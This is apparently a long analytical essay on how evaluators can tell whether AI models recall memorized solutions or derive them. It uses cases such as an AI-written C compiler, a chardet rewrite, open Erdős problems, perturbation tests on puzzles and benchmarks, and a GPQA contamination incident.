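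Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, calls this "a clean-room implementation" and says that Claude had no internet access while it worked. That is a weaker condition than a traditional clean room, because it doesn't restrict what Claude had seen in training. Carlini also used GCC, a standard open-source compiler, to help the agents when they got stuck on the Linux kernel. GCC compiled most of the files and Claude's compiler the rest, so that the agents could trace a failure to particular files. The agents could see GCC's output this way, but not how its code worked.

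Chris Lattner helped create LLVM and its C compiler, Clang, the likely sources for Claude's compiler. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Lattner found a design like LLVM's, with components such as GetElementPtr and Mem2Reg that any LLVM developer would recognize. Lattner concludes that Claude "effectively translated large swaths" of LLVM and GCC into Rust, and sees nothing novel in the compiler. Lattner doesn't regard this as a fault, having learned from GCC while building Clang. The article doesn't compare the code side by side, however, so it better supports the claim that Claude remembered the design than the claim that it translated the code. It also mentions that other people have noticed a strong resemblance between some of the compiler's standard headers and existing ones. The C standard fixes much of what those files must declare, so some resemblance was inevitable.

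Derek Jones, who has written commercial compilers, recalls a similar suspicion in Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*. Jones thought at first that such well-organized code must be pieces of existing compilers. But searches for a selection of its comments found no matches, and its style, with functions calling functions many layers deep, was unlike that of nearly every human compiler writer. Jones then tested the compiler on rarely used features of C from a book of examples, and it handled complex numbers, unusual characters in names and awkward rules about where a name is valid.

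The compiler did badly at rejecting invalid programs. For example, it accepted arithmetic on whole data structures and two declarations of the same name in the same place. GCC and Clang catch such errors, so a faithful translation of either should have caught them too. Jones suggests that Claude learned from programs that compile, which contain no such errors. Another possible reason is that the project's tests mostly rewarded compiling valid programs. Lattner independently noticed design choices that seemed aimed at passing tests. If the tests determined which parts Claude wrote, it could have left out the checks even while working from a memory of GCC.

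### Why recalled text cannot explain these programs

It is very hard to explain either program as recalled text. GCC and LLVM are written mostly in C and C++, so a passage recalled from either would not compile in a Rust project. Every part of the new compiler also has to fit the other parts, which exist nowhere else. The old chardet code would not run inside the new pipeline, and JPlag would have detected a recalled copy even with every name changed. These observations are very improbable if Claude was reproducing stored code and unsurprising if it was writing new code, so they count heavily against reproduction.

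The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, points out that the compiler's agents did not produce a reliable assembler, the component that turns symbolic instructions into numerical codes. He argues that a memorized program should have helped most there, because the work is mechanical. The failure is evidence against the idea that models store everything they see and unpack it on request, but hardly anyone who suspects retrieval in a particular case needs to believe that. Carlini also lists the assembler and linker among the last parts that Claude began, so Claude may have had less time to work on them.

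In a smaller experiment that shows more of the process, antirez gave Claude documentation and test programs for the Z80, a 1970s processor, and had it write an emulator, a program that imitates the processor, without using the internet. In 20 or 30 minutes, without human guidance, Claude wrote about 1,200 lines of C that passed two demanding sets of tests. It added the processor's instructions a group at a time and fixed bugs as it found them, much as a human programmer would. A model reciting a finished emulator would have had less reason to make and correct mistakes, but Claude could have recalled many short pieces and assembled them. Afterwards antirez asked new sessions of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to look for signs of theft, and they reported only common techniques and features that the Z80 requires. That check relied on AI agents to notice resemblances, so it is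 less convincing than a comparison that other people could repeat.

### What a low similarity score leaves open

Critics of the chardet rewrite mostly accept that its text is new but dispute what that implies. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp, a very different language, would have little measurable similarity to the original, yet most people would call it derived. Luka Kladaric argues in *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* that if a model trained on some code produces an equivalent program and a plagiarism detector finds no match, that may only mean that "the laundering was effective."

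Moumoula and colleagues gave coding agents six open-source Python projects and told them to rewrite each from scratch, with the original code in front of them. Three agents made three attempts at each project, or 54 in all. The median similarity to the original, as measured by JPlag, was 12.6%, and 42 of the rewrites scored below 25%. Most also passed tests comparing their behaviour with the original's, though the tests covered only part of each program. In a separate trial on one project, the researchers asked for a line-by-line rewrite with new names, and the median rose to 64%. JPlag does detect that kind of copying, so a high score is still good evidence of it.

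Rewrites of different projects, which had no reason to resemble each other, scored up to 10.5% against each other. Of the 54 rewrites, 22 scored no higher than that against their own originals. If every independently written program also scored 10.5% or less, such a score would be only about two and a half times as probable for an independent program as for a rewrite made with the original open, which is modest evidence of independence. Chardet's maximum of 1.30% is somewhat stronger evidence because it is lower than the score of any rewrite in the study, but the gap is small, since the lowest rewrite scored 1.8%.

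The scores also varied greatly between identical runs. Claude's three rewrites of Algo, a program for setting up private networks, scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. For every combination of agent and project, at least one of the three attempts scored below 25%. Someone who wanted a low score could keep running the agent and publish the best result. There is no sign that Blanchard did this, but a single score means little unless readers know how many attempts came before it.

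These agents could consult the source as they worked, but an evaluator usually wants to know what a model remembers from training. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had seen particular functions in training with reference models that had not. It counted a function as functionally memorized if only the exposed model wrote code that behaved the same way, in a form different enough for textual comparison to miss it. Across four open models and five programming languages, 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions with meaningful logic met this definition. The rates are low, but they show that a model can reproduce the logic of a solution without its text. The study tested single functions, so it did not measure how often a model reuses the plan of a whole program.

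Much of what an expert spends years learning about compilers is the overall plan. If Lattner is right about the design, Claude recalled that plan but still had to write and debug the 100,000 lines that implement it. An evaluator interested in programming skill would say Claude worked out a lot, but one interested in whether Claude can invent a compiler design would not.

### Similarity that comes from the problem

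Comparing designs instead of text risks mistaking independent work for copying, because people who solve the same problem often arrive at similar designs. Blanchard compared chardet with Google's encoding detector, IBM's, and chardetng, which Henri Sivonen wrote for the Firefox browser without reusing any code from Mozilla's old detector. All three detectors, like version 7.0.0 of chardet, first look for a marker that some files have at the start, then discard the encodings in which the bytes would be invalid, and rank the remaining candidates by how common their characters or character pairs are.

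The detectors are not fully independent, since Sivonen worked at Mozilla and IBM's detector drew on the same Mozilla research paper as the original chardet. But their code is separate, and their agreement suggests that anyone who builds a good detector is likely to settle on similar steps. Finding those steps in the new chardet is therefore weak evidence that Claude took them from the old one.

Moumoula and colleagues ran into the same problem when they looked for traces of the original that JPlag might miss, such as distinctive constants, configuration values and external libraries. The rewrites kept far more of these than unrelated projects shared. But one of the researchers also wrote a new version of each program from a specification, without copying from the original, and these versions contained slightly more of the selected details than the rewrites, 49.7% against 44.5% on average.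 Anyone who writes a face-swapping tool, for example, will probably use the same image libraries. The comparison is limited, because there was only one such version per project and the researcher had already read the originals, but it shows why a resemblance should be compared with other solutions to the same problem, just as Cooper and colleagues need unseen passages to judge memorized text. The names that Lattner recognized in the compiler are stronger evidence, because C does not require anyone to call an operation GetElementPtr.

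A new design can also come from a source other than the old code. Public detectors such as chardetng may well have been in Claude's training data, so the new chardet could differ from the old one and still follow a plan Claude remembered from one of them. It could also follow Blanchard's plan, since Blanchard set the requirements and worked out a design document with Claude before coding began. Moumoula and colleagues recommend relying more on records of how code was produced than on similarity scores. Such records can show which files an agent opened and who proposed the design, as Blanchard's transcripts do, but they can't show what the model remembered from its training.

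## The view that retrieval and derivation are matters of degree

If Lattner is right, Claude's C compiler combines a recalled design with newly written code, so neither "retrieved" nor "derived" describes the whole program. On a third view, most answers are similar mixtures, and an evaluator should ask how much of each came from memory.

The idea is familiar in mathematics, where nearly every proof relies on earlier results. A proof that uses ten known theorems and adds one new lemma may be excellent research, but restating a published proof in new notation adds no new mathematics.

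### Degrees of contamination

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay that grew out of a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) lists what developers frequently don't disclose when they announce that an AI system has solved an open problem. The list includes the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help and "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature", meaning how much of the solution already existed. Tao mentions contamination only in passing, but Tao's word "degree" implies that it is a quantity, whereas evaluators usually ask only whether a test item was in the training data.

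Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, take up Tao's phrase and describe a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution that is already in the literature, and so in its training data. Towards the other end, the model applies or recombines known results and techniques in ways that can amount to real research, though the solution still draws on earlier work. They add that it can be hard to judge where a given solution lies.

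In January 2026, Tao had posted a related spectrum on Mastodon, covering AI-assisted solutions to problems posed by the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős. The spectrum began with solutions that AI found entirely by itself. These were short and mostly followed a standard technique, and for many of them people found an earlier proof of a very similar result. The next two categories were AI modifications of existing solutions and complicated collaborations in which AI proved key steps. The last was difficult papers by people who used AI only for secondary tasks such as finding references. Tao saw a trade-off in which greater AI involvement went with less difficulty or novelty.

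That trade-off weakened within months. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem from 1946, without human help. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces crucial ideas in the argument to earlier papers. An AI can therefore produce a new and important solution on its own even when much of the content comes from the literature.

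### Why open problems remove the stored answer but not the stored methods

FrontierMath Erdős is a benchmark from Epoch AI, an organization that measures AI progress. It contains 68 conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 still open there. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A model trained before August 2026 had no complete solution to reproduce.

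The model could still have learned every technique that a solution needs. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famously difficult problem may need only a small, overlooked change to a known method. The benchmark also gives models an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. In an earlier test on other conjectures, access to these papers made no difference to accuracy. The models may have already known the relevant methods, or they may have used the papers poorly.

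A problem marked as open may also have a forgotten solution. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that screened 700 conjectures marked as open in Bloom's database, first with AI and then with human experts. The project settled 13, eight of them by finding an existing solution in the literature. A solved problem is less likely to be marked as open in FrontierMath Erdős, because mathematicians have studied most of its problems closely for decades. There is also some direct evidence against the recall of a single stored proof. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, proved one of the conjectures four times, and on a first look Adamczewski and Bloom counted three distinct arguments.

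Epoch AI's *AI in math* dates the benchmark's announcement to 1 September 2026. By then, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures, with one attempt and a $300 budget for each, and four other models had resolved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra resolved 5 in total. By 2 December, however, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), AI systems or people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis.

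Each new proof also makes the benchmark less useful, because later models may train on that proof. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest removing any conjecture that was resolved before a model's training cutoff and comparing models on the rest. Removing these conjectures again rules out stored answers but not stored methods, and every published solution adds to the methods that later models can learn.

### How the Erdős register sorts results

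A public wiki about AI work on Erdős problems used a simple version of this scale. When contributors judged that people had played no significant part in a result, they sorted the result by whether comparable literature existed and whether anyone knew of that literature beforehand. The wiki is no longer updated, and its last data are from 30 June 2026. Jiang and colleagues counted the entries, some of which concern the same problem.

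| Category | Comparable literature | Problems | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | None identified | 57 | 61 |
| AI alongside literature | Identified afterwards | 24 | 25 |
| AI building on literature | Known beforehand | 37 | 38 |
| Human–AI collaboration (significant human part) | Varies | 116 | 132 |

The second category most resembles the cases discussed here. In these cases, the model gave a solution, and somebody later found comparable work that may well have been in its training data. The model could have recalled that work or arrived at the same idea independently, and the category doesn't distinguish between the two.

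The first category is provisional, because an entry moves to the second when someone finds earlier work. Of the 86 entries in the two categories, 25 (29%) had already turned out to have comparable literature, and further searching can only raise that share.

Jiang and colleagues warn against reading the counts as success rates. The wiki mixed full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones, and it didn't record how many problems people had tried without success. The categories are also coarse. "Comparable literature" could mean a complete proof of the same theorem or a similar argument for a related theorem, and an evaluator who cares about degree would want to distinguish them.

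### Counting the hints a solver would need

In his part of the *Remarks*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by its "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Gowers replaces the computer with experts and uses the length of the shortest string of bits that would give them enough hints to reconstruct the proof.

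The bits come from an imaginary hint book, in which the most commonly useful hints have the shortest codes. "Look for a proof" and "look for a counterexample" might take one bit each. Ideas already in the literature take few or no bits, because an expert either knows them or needs only a general hint to look them up. The measure counts what a solver must add to existing knowledge.

Experts could do without a hint of k bits by trying all 2^k possible hints. Gowers therefore adjusts the measure to something like

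2^k + t

where t is the time needed to reconstruct the proof with the hint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trying one hint takes an hour. A 3-bit hint that leaves 1,000 hours of work gives 8 + 1,000 = 1,008. A more helpful 8-bit hint that leaves 40 hours gives 256 + 40 = 296, and a 12-bit hint that leaves only 2 hours gives 4,096 + 2 = 4,098. The 8-bit hint is the best of the three, because the longer one would take too long to find by trial.

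A hint also carries more information when it is surprising. Most experts believed the unit distance conjecture, so a hint to look for a counterexample would have given them more than one bit of information. If they had put the chance of a counterexample at 5%, the hint would have carried log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits.

Gowers suspects that the whole hint sequence for the disproof would be fairly short, because many of the ideas were already in the literature. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's human proof about a related Erdős problem would have needed a much longer sequence, because it brought in several surprising ideas. He calls these estimates wild speculation, but they suggest that a model with a vast store of methods could solve a famous problem by trying many short combinations of known ideas.

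For a problem whose solution was in the training data, the hint length roughly indicates how much a model would have had to find to derive the answer. It doesn't show whether the model derived it, because a model that recited a proof with a long hint sequence would have needed none of the hints.

### Comparing descriptions with and without the earlier work

Another measure looks at how much an earlier work helps in describing a later one. Scheffler, Tromer and Varia proposed it for copyright disputes in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (2022). They compare how much new information somebody needs to produce the later work with the earlier one in hand, and how much without its protected parts. Adapted to a model's solution, a simplified version is

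saving = L(y | b) − L(y | b, x)

Here y is the model's solution, x is the published one, and b is the background knowledge that any competent solver has. L is the length in bits of the shortest description of y, given the terms after the vertical bar. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model's solution | Bits without the published solution | Bits with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published proof in new notation | 2,000 | 40 | 1,960 (98%) |
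| The published construction, with a new second half | 2,000 | 900 | 1,100 (55%) |
| A different proof | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 (5%) |
| A routine solution of a few lines | 50 | 20 | 30 (60%) |

The first proof takes only 40 bits to describe once the published one is available, enough to specify which symbols to change. The published proof could have supplied a little over half of the information in the second. The percentage is similar for the routine solution, but the saving is only 30 bits because background knowledge already determines most of its few lines. An evaluator should therefore look at the number of bits saved as well as the percentage.

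This measure handles Corbet's example of chardet translated into Lisp better than a plagiarism detector does. Anyone who has the original can describe the result very briefly as "Translate chardet into Lisp", so the saving would be large. The measure also gives proper weight to a recalled construction that contains the whole difficulty of a proof, since the routine steps around it take few bits to describe with or without the published version.

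Applying it is harder, because no algorithm can find the shortest description of every text. An evaluator has to estimate the lengths, for example from the probabilities that a language model gives to the text. The choice of background also matters, as it does in Morris and colleagues' definition of memorization, which subtracts in a similar way. If b leaves out a technique that every specialist knows, the technique will be credited to the published solution.

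The saving is also an upper limit on what memory of the published solution contributed, because even two people who found the same construction independently would produce descriptions with a large saving.

### How closely answers follow the training data

In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2025) measured how closely models' outputs follow their training data across whole sets of questions. They define *distributional memorization* as the correlation between the probabilities a model gives to its outputs and the frequency of related material in its training data. They worked with Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. For each task, they counted how often related phrases from the questions and answers, such as a phrase and its translation, occurred together in that data.

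The correlation was strongest for factual questions, where it also grew with the size of the model. In translation and mathematical reasoning, larger models performed better but produced more novel outputs. The difference between facts and mathematics agrees with what Ruis and colleagues found.

The Pythia models are small by current standards, and a correlation over many questions can't show how a model reached any one answer. A model could recall a complete solution to one rare problem even if its outputs generally had little to do with phrase frequencies. The study therefore supports the idea that reliance on memory varies by task, but an evaluator can't use it to rule out recall for a particular answer in mathematics.

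### Predicting performance on new problems

A practical evaluator might find all of this irrelevant. Someone who wants to use a model for new work has to judge whether its benchmark score predicts how well it will do that work, and knowing that 55% of its answers came from memory doesn't settle the question.

Those who favour degrees can reply that the answer depends on what the model recalled, since a recalled method helps with every problem it fits and a recalled answer helps with only one. Results on two benchmarks without published solutions show that dividing problems into seen and unseen isn't enough. First Proof (2026) tested systems on ten research problems known to have solutions of at most 12 pages, and Tao explains that the project uses problems whose solutions have never appeared online. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of the 10, and ProofCouncil, a system built on it, solved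 9. A month earlier, the pre-release version of Astra had resolved only 2 of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős.

The model could not have recalled a known answer in either case. Part of the gap may come from the format, since FrontierMath Erdős required proofs in Lean and First Proof accepted ordinary prose. But many mathematicians who knew the standard methods had also failed to settle the Erdős conjectures, whereas somebody had already found a short solution to each First Proof problem. A score on one set would have poorly predicted the score on the other, even with no contamination in the usual sense.

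The reply works only if the evaluator can tell how much the new problems will demand beyond known methods. Gowers's measure might one day help with that, but he offers it as an informal idea, and Scheffler, Tromer and Varia designed theirs to compare two existing works. Neither proposal came with a test of whether it predicts success on new problems. Until there is one, an evaluator who needs a prediction is better off trying the model on new problems that resemble the intended work. This can take a lot of work. First Proof brought together thirty expert reviewers to grade solutions to ten problems. Altering problems with known answers takes much less work.

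## Does a drop in accuracy on altered problems show retrieval?

In a perturbation test, an evaluator alters known problems and compares a model's accuracy on the original and altered versions. Suppose a problem asks how many pencils there are in 17 boxes of 24. The evaluator could reword the question, replace the pencils with lemons, change 24 to 26, or add that three of the boxes are empty. The first two changes leave the answer at 408, but the last two give a different answer.

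A model that works out its answers should still answer correctly after any of the four changes, provided the change doesn't make the problem harder. Whether a model that recalls its answers should also do so depends on what triggers the memory.

| Change | Recalls the answer only from familiar wording | Recalls the answer however the question is worded | Derives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, same answer | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds |
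| New numbers or structure, new answer | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds |

Rewording can therefore expose only recall that depends on familiar words. Also, a model that relies on recall can often work out the answer when recall fails, and the table doesn't account for this.

According to *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), small random changes to a prompt should make a model's performance collapse on text it has memorized but decline gradually on other text. The paper's example is GPT-4o continuing either a famous Shakespeare poem or a BBC text too recent to be in its training data. This prediction applies poorly to problems with answers. Changing one digit can alter the whole calculation, so a model that works out its answers may also fail abruptly.

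### Knights and Knaves

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) developed the method on puzzles they could generate and then train models on. In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must say who is which. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights." If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false and Bob would be a knight. Bob's statement would then be true, making Ann a knight, which is a contradiction. So Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave.

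The researchers' program makes two kinds of change. A problem-level change replaces all or part of someone's statement so that the solution changes. If Bob instead says "At least one of us is a knave", Ann becomes the knave and Bob the knight. A language-level change keeps the logical structure. The study's companion page, *How to Measure Memorization in Reasoning Tasks*, gives the examples of renaming Oliver and Jacob as Elowen and Osiris, or calling the knights and knaves saints and sinners. The program can also reorder the statements or swap the roles, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth.

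The memorization score combines accuracy on the original puzzles with the losses after a change:

memorization score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

The consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after they are altered. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and still solves 54 of those 90 after they are altered. Its accuracy is 0.9, its consistency ratio is 54/90 = 0.6, and its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36, which is the share of all 100 puzzles that it solved only in their original form. A model that solves every puzzle both times scores 0, but so does a model that solves none. Xie and colleagues therefore read a low score as a sign of reasoning only when accuracy is high.

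A model with no memory of the puzzles can also score well above zero. If it solves any puzzle of this type 70% of the time, it will solve about 70 of 100 originals and, by chance, fail the variants of about 21 of those, for a score of 0.21. In general, a model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt will score about p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, training them further on a small set of puzzles. For most puzzle sizes they used 1,000 puzzles, either with worked solutions or with answers alone. Memorization scores reached about 50% on the training puzzles with eight people, twice the most that luck could produce if the variants were no harder than the originals. Among puzzles the models had solved, they also generally failed the altered version more often when the original was in the training set than when they had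 never seen it. This comparison is better evidence of memorization than the score because both sets were altered in the same ways.

Swapping the roles reduced accuracy almost to zero and produced the highest scores, about 80% for Llama3-8B. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models may have ignored the new definitions because they associate knights with honesty. If so, the largest drop in the study came from the ordinary meaning of "knight" rather than from memory of the puzzles.

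The same fine-tuning also taught the models to solve new puzzles. Accuracy on unseen puzzles rose as the memorization score rose, and training on puzzles with a given number of people generally helped with puzzles of other sizes. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only their answers, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Llama3-8B improved even when every training answer was wrong about at least one person, so it can't have gained simply by storing complete answers. GPT-4o-mini improved when at most half the answers were wrong, but not when all of them were.

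Llama3-8B's memorization score rose during training, even though the model failed a smaller share of its solved training puzzles when they were altered. The score can rise because it multiplies that share by the model's accuracy on the original puzzles. For example, a hypothetical model that solves 30% of the puzzles and fails 90% of those when they are altered has a score of 0.27. If it later solves 95% and fails 60% of those when they are altered, its score rises to 0.57, even though it handles alterations much better. A rising score therefore doesn't mean that a model has stopped reasoning.

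### When the variants are harder or faulty

Evaluators have less control with real benchmarks, because they usually don't know what a model trained on and have to create the variants themselves. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, took about 100 questions from six MMLU subjects and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each. One was a paraphrase, and the other referred to key people or things indirectly, as a question might say "the president who issued the Emancipation Proclamation" instead of "Lincoln". The correct answer was supposed to stay the same. Across six models, average accuracy fell by 5.1 percentage points on the paraphrases and 7.0 on the indirect versions.

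The indirect versions are harder because the reader has to identify Lincoln before starting on the question, so we would expect a model that reasons well but not perfectly to do worse on them. Reddy M and Karmakar's claim that a model relying purely on reasoning would show no drop holds only if the two versions are equally hard, and they did not test people on both.

The largest drops, 19.8 points each, were in law and ethics. Reddy M and Karmakar link these drops to the high share of questions they found online, but the highest shares they cite come from related subjects with nine questions each, such as philosophy and accounting. Based on their figures, the comparison seems to have used 16 questions per subject. If GPT-4o had accidentally changed the correct answer to three law questions that every model had got right, that alone would have lowered accuracy in law by almost 19 points. This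 could easily happen, because the answer to a legal question often depends on exact wording.

The study's figures also conflict with each other. When the results are averaged by subject, accuracy on the original questions is 66.0%, not 61.5%, and the drop on the indirect versions is 11.5 points. The conflict probably comes from the scores on the original questions for GPT-4o (58.8%) and GPT-4o-mini (52.9%). Every other model score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 96, but these two correspond to 10 and 9 out of 17. The subject averages imply that the two models together answered about 69% of the original questions correctly. GPT-4o's surprising improvement on the paraphrases it had written, from 58.8% to 67.7%, may therefore be an error.

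DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual form of memorization. A simpler explanation is that their software failed to read many of the model's answers. If so, the model's small drop in accuracy on the altered questions is weak evidence about whether it retrieved its answers.

LingOly-TOO, a benchmark of language puzzles, alters its problems more carefully. The puzzles come from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, and the solver has to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. LingOly-TOO swaps letters according to rules designed for each puzzle, so the words look different but the reasoning stays the same. It includes up to six respelled versions of each of 82 problems. All 11 models tested did noticeably worse on the respelled versions. The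 best, Claude 3.7, got 43.6% of those answers exactly right, and the others scored below 31%.

The creators also ran a randomized study with people, whose scores differed much less between the two spellings. This makes it unlikely that the respelled puzzles are much harder in general, though respelling may hinder a model in ways it doesn't hinder a person. For example, an unfamiliar spelling breaks words into unusual tokens.

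Another experiment removed the examples needed to solve the puzzles. OpenAI's o1-preview still answered about 7% of the questions correctly in the original spelling, but less than 1% after respelling. It must have used outside knowledge for some of its answers to the original puzzles, but that could have been a memory of the answer or knowledge of the language. A model that knows some of the language can translate a sentence without ever having seen the puzzle. The creators found GPT-4o doing this, and the gap between spellings tended to be larger for languages with more written material.

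### When the drop comes from chance

*Reveree*, the study of recalled flags in security challenges, also measured how changes to the challenges affected the models' success rates. Agents first attempted the challenges with the program files available. The researchers then took the challenges each model had solved, renamed them or paraphrased their descriptions by hand without changing the task itself, and ran the model again. The table shows how many percentage points each model's success rate fell from its starting value of 100%.

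| Model | picoCTF, renamed | picoCTF, paraphrased | NYU-CTF, renamed | NYU-CTF, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 0 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Codex | 5 | 5 | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 30.0 | 25.0 |

These drops were larger on NYU-CTF than on picoCTF, the only collection from which a model had recalled exact flags. If the drops measured recall of the flags, they should have been larger on picoCTF. One reason they weren't may be that renaming a challenge doesn't change its flag, so a model that has memorized the flag can still output it.

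Chance is another likely reason for the drop. The researchers reran only the challenges that a model had solved, and gave it one attempt at each. Some of the original successes will have been lucky, so the model would fail some of those challenges on a second attempt even if nothing had changed. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each challenge in one half of a set and a 30% chance in the other half. It will solve 60% of the set on the first attempt. On a second attempt at the same challenges, it will solve only 75% of those it solved before, a drop of 25 points that doesn't involve memory.

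Luck should matter more on NYU-CTF, which is much harder. In the original runs, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 93% of the picoCTF challenges but only 48% of the NYU-CTF ones. *Reveree* also gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. When four models attempted the challenges with four different styles of prompt, all four styles succeeded in only 72% of the cases where at least one did. Some of that variation comes from the prompts, but it shows that a model that solves a challenge once often fails on another attempt. The counts are also small, since 18.8 points for Codex on NYU-CTF appears to be three challenges out of 16.

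Running the unchanged challenges a second time would have shown how much of each drop was due to chance. It also helps to test every problem in both versions, including those the model originally got wrong, because chance gains can then offset chance losses. Even then, chance could still explain a drop. Suppose a model is tested on both versions of 100 questions, and gets 20 right only in their original form and 10 right only in their altered form. Its accuracy has dropped by 10 points, but if chance alone had caused the 30 differences, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten.

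### When the model trained on paraphrases

A model can also pass a rewording test because it was trained on reworded versions of the questions. This happened with GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The best score on its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, is 95.45% in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Smaller open models still have room to improve.

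In July 2026, a German consortium released Soofi S, an open model for German and English. Its training data included QA-base, a collection of reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks. Outsiders soon found that the collection also contained reworded questions from the GPQA test, in English and in machine-translated German. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in a revised version of their report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. The consortium's software had selected questions labeled "train". GPQA has no separate practice questions, and the website that hosts it gives its only set of questions that label by default.

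During the phase of training that included QA-base, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%. The rise was gradual and similar in size to the gains on other tests, such as 9.0 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU and 18.3 on HumanEval, a programming test. Droste and colleagues conclude that the training curves can't be used to tell the effect of the reworded questions from a real improvement. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported at launch that Soofi S beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond. Nobody has measured how much of that lead came from the reworded questions. Doing so would require retraining the model without them.

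Soofi S was trained on paraphrases of the official GPQA questions, so the official wording was already unfamiliar to it. Rewording the questions again would have compared one unfamiliar wording with another, and accuracy would probably have dropped little or not at all. Translating them into German might not have helped either. Changing the quantities or conditions so that the correct answers also changed would have been a better test, but someone with graduate-level knowledge would have had to write and check the new questions.

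The consortium removed GPQA from its results and removed the affected questions from QA-base. It now checks which part of each benchmark is meant for training, which would have prevented this mistake. It also screens its training data for runs of words shared with test questions, but Spiesberger and colleagues' results with standard filters suggest that this screening is much less useful against reworded questions.

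### Separating familiarity from difficulty

Unseen problems provide the most useful comparison. The evaluator makes the same kind of change to problems that the model has certainly or probably not seen, and subtracts the drop on those from the drop on the familiar ones:

excess drop = (drop on familiar problems) − (drop on unseen problems)

If altering the problems lowers accuracy from 80% to 66% on familiar problems and from 62% to 55% on unseen ones, the excess drop is 14 − 7 = 7 points. The unseen problems should be about as hard as the familiar ones, because accuracy has less room to fall when the model originally solves fewer problems. Chen and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind when they disguised programming tasks that were newer than the model.

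*VeRA* (2026) applies the idea to competition mathematics. It turned each problem into a small program that computes the answer from the problem's numbers, then used the program to create versions with new numbers. It also checked that each program gave the right answer to the original problem, and experts reviewed every new version of the competition problems. These checks guard against the faulty variants that may have affected the MMLU study. Average accuracy fell by 7.08 points on problems from the 2025 AIME, and by about twice as much on those from 2024, which had been public for a year longer.

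The difference between the two years suggests that familiarity matters, but the new numbers could also make the arithmetic harder. The researchers therefore included Beyond-AIME, a less widely used set of problems at least as hard as the hardest from AIME. If harder arithmetic were the main cause, accuracy should fall there as well. *VeRA* concludes from these comparisons that the new versions detect familiarity with specific AIME problems. Since the new numbers usually change the answer, the test can also detect a model that knows the original answer in any wording.

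Testing the variants on experts can show whether the changes made the problems ambiguous or much harder. If they did, a model's drop in accuracy is weak evidence that it relied on memory. But some changes that people handle easily may confuse a model for reasons unrelated to memory, as the respelling in the language puzzles might. Making the same changes to problems the model hasn't seen is a better check for this, because the model would be confused by those too.

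### What a correct answer to the variant shows

A correct answer to a variant is evidence that the model can solve that kind of problem, but it isn't evidence of how the model reached the original answer. Xie and colleagues nevertheless labeled a training puzzle as solved by reasoning if the model also solved its variant, and as solved by memorization if it did not. They then tried to predict these labels from the text of the puzzle and the model's response, with modest success. Either label can be wrong, since a model can recall the original answer and then derive the answer to the variant, or derive the original answer and then make a mistake on the variant.

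Suppose a model can work out the answers to 90% of problems of a certain kind. It will solve 90% of the variants whether it recalled the original answers or worked them out, so a correct answer to a variant has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds of retrieval. But it removes one argument for retrieval, that the model couldn't have found the original answer any other way.

Repeated failure is more informative because a model that fails on many variants no harder than the original probably couldn't have derived the original answer reliably. That makes recall a more likely explanation for its success. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether a wrong answer came from an arithmetic slip or from repeating the old answer.

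## Does repeating the old answer to a changed problem show retrieval?

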